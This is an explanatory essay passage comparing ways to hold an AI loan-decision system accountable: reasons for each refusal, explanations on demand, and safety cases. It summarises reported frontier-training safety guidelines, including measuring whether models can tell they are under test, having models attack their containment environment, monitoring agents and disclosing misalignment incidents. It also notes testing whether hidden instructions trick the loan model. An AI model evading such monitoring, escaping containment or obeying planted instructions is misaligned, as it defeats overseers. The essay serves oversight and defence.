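| Explain on demand | Store the record and keep the model available, then investigate if the applicant or an examiner asks |
| Make a safety case | Show before launch that the whole system is safe enough for deciding loans |

#### Reasons for important decisions

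Under the rule on important decisions, the lender keeps the same process record for all 2,000 daily applications, including approvals. If it refuses 600 of them, it also has to give each of those applicants a reason and test it. It might do this by running five altered versions of each refused application 20 times each, for a total of 60,000 runs a day. That is 30 times as many as the decisions themselves need if each takes one run. The testing adds substantial work, but software can do nearly all of it.

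Somebody has to decide which outputs are important. A refusal clearly is, and so is an offer at a much higher interest rate. But a lender might avoid giving reasons by telling difficult applicants that their forms were incomplete, or by leaving their applications pending. So the rule should depend on what happens to the applicant, whatever the lender calls it. It could require the lender to give a reason whenever an application doesn't end in a loan on the standard terms within, say, 30 days.

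#### Explanations on demand

The lender would have much less work if it explained only the refusals that people question. If 5% of refused applicants ask, it would get 30 requests a day. Answering them would take 3,000 runs and, at half an hour per request, 15 hours of staff time. A person could look at each case, and in a serious dispute the lender might ask the supplier to examine the model's internals.

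The lender has to prepare for requests it may never get. It needs a complete record, and a contract that requires the supplier to keep the old version of the model for as long as people can ask for an explanation. It also needs to choose its explanation method in advance, so that it can't pick a convenient explanation once it knows what the applicant suspects.

The bigger weakness is that people ask for an explanation only if they suspect something. An applicant whose refusal letter cites her debts has no obvious reason to wonder whether her postcode played a part. Confident people with some knowledge of the law will ask more often than others, and they may not be the ones the system treats worst. An examiner could correct for this by demanding explanations of randomly chosen refusals, including some that nobody has questioned.

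#### A safety case for the whole system

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers of the most capable models use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Such an explanation concerns the developer's confidence in the system as a whole rather than individual outputs.

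In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines include:

- checking the training tasks and the programs that grade them, and not letting automated graders see the model's reasoning
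- measuring whether models can tell that they are under test, and setting thresholds that would block a run
- having models from the current training run attack the environment meant to contain them, so that people can close the gaps
- monitoring agents as they act, and storing their transcripts so that nobody can alter them
- recording dissenting views, including accounts of how the run could go wrong
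- investigating the root causes of misalignment incidents and disclosing them publicly

In the Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, Yang (2026) adds that several senior managers would review each safety case and any one of them could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of models inside or outside the company.

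OpenAI proposes to keep records of what all its agents do, look for causes when something goes wrong, and make a general argument that the run is safe, rather than explain every output. Compared with a strict rule that every output must be explainable, this approach better fits the evidence on what each kind of explanation can establish. By 18 November, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

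The main danger is that the company writes the argument for a conclusion it wants. A safety case can be as plausible and misleading as a letter to a refused applicant. The managers with a veto also work for the company, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee its decisions. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full list would greatly improve on present practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants the company to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if the company's safeguards stop the attempt. Otherwise, a developer could report few incidents from a model that repeatedly attempts to misbehave.

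For the lender, a safety case might claim that the system is safe enough to decide personal loans of up to $20,000 without a clerk. It would have to support several smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It wrongly refuses at most 2% of people who would repay | Loans to a random sample of applicants it would have refused |
| Surnames and postcodes don't affect its decisions | Fifty thousand invented applications |
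| Hidden instructions don't get anyone a loan | Attempts by outside testers to trick it |
| The lender can notice a fault and stop the system within a day | Monitoring, complete records and regular drills |

An examiner could challenge each of these claims separately. For example, the examiner might point out that the invented applications contained no uploaded documents, or that the supplier has updated the model since the tests. If a claim fails, the lender has to repair the system or limit what it decides, and it can discover the failure without explaining 2,000 outputs a day. The document would be of very little use to a refused applicant, though, because a system that wrongly refuses 2% of good borrowers is working as promised even if she is one of them.
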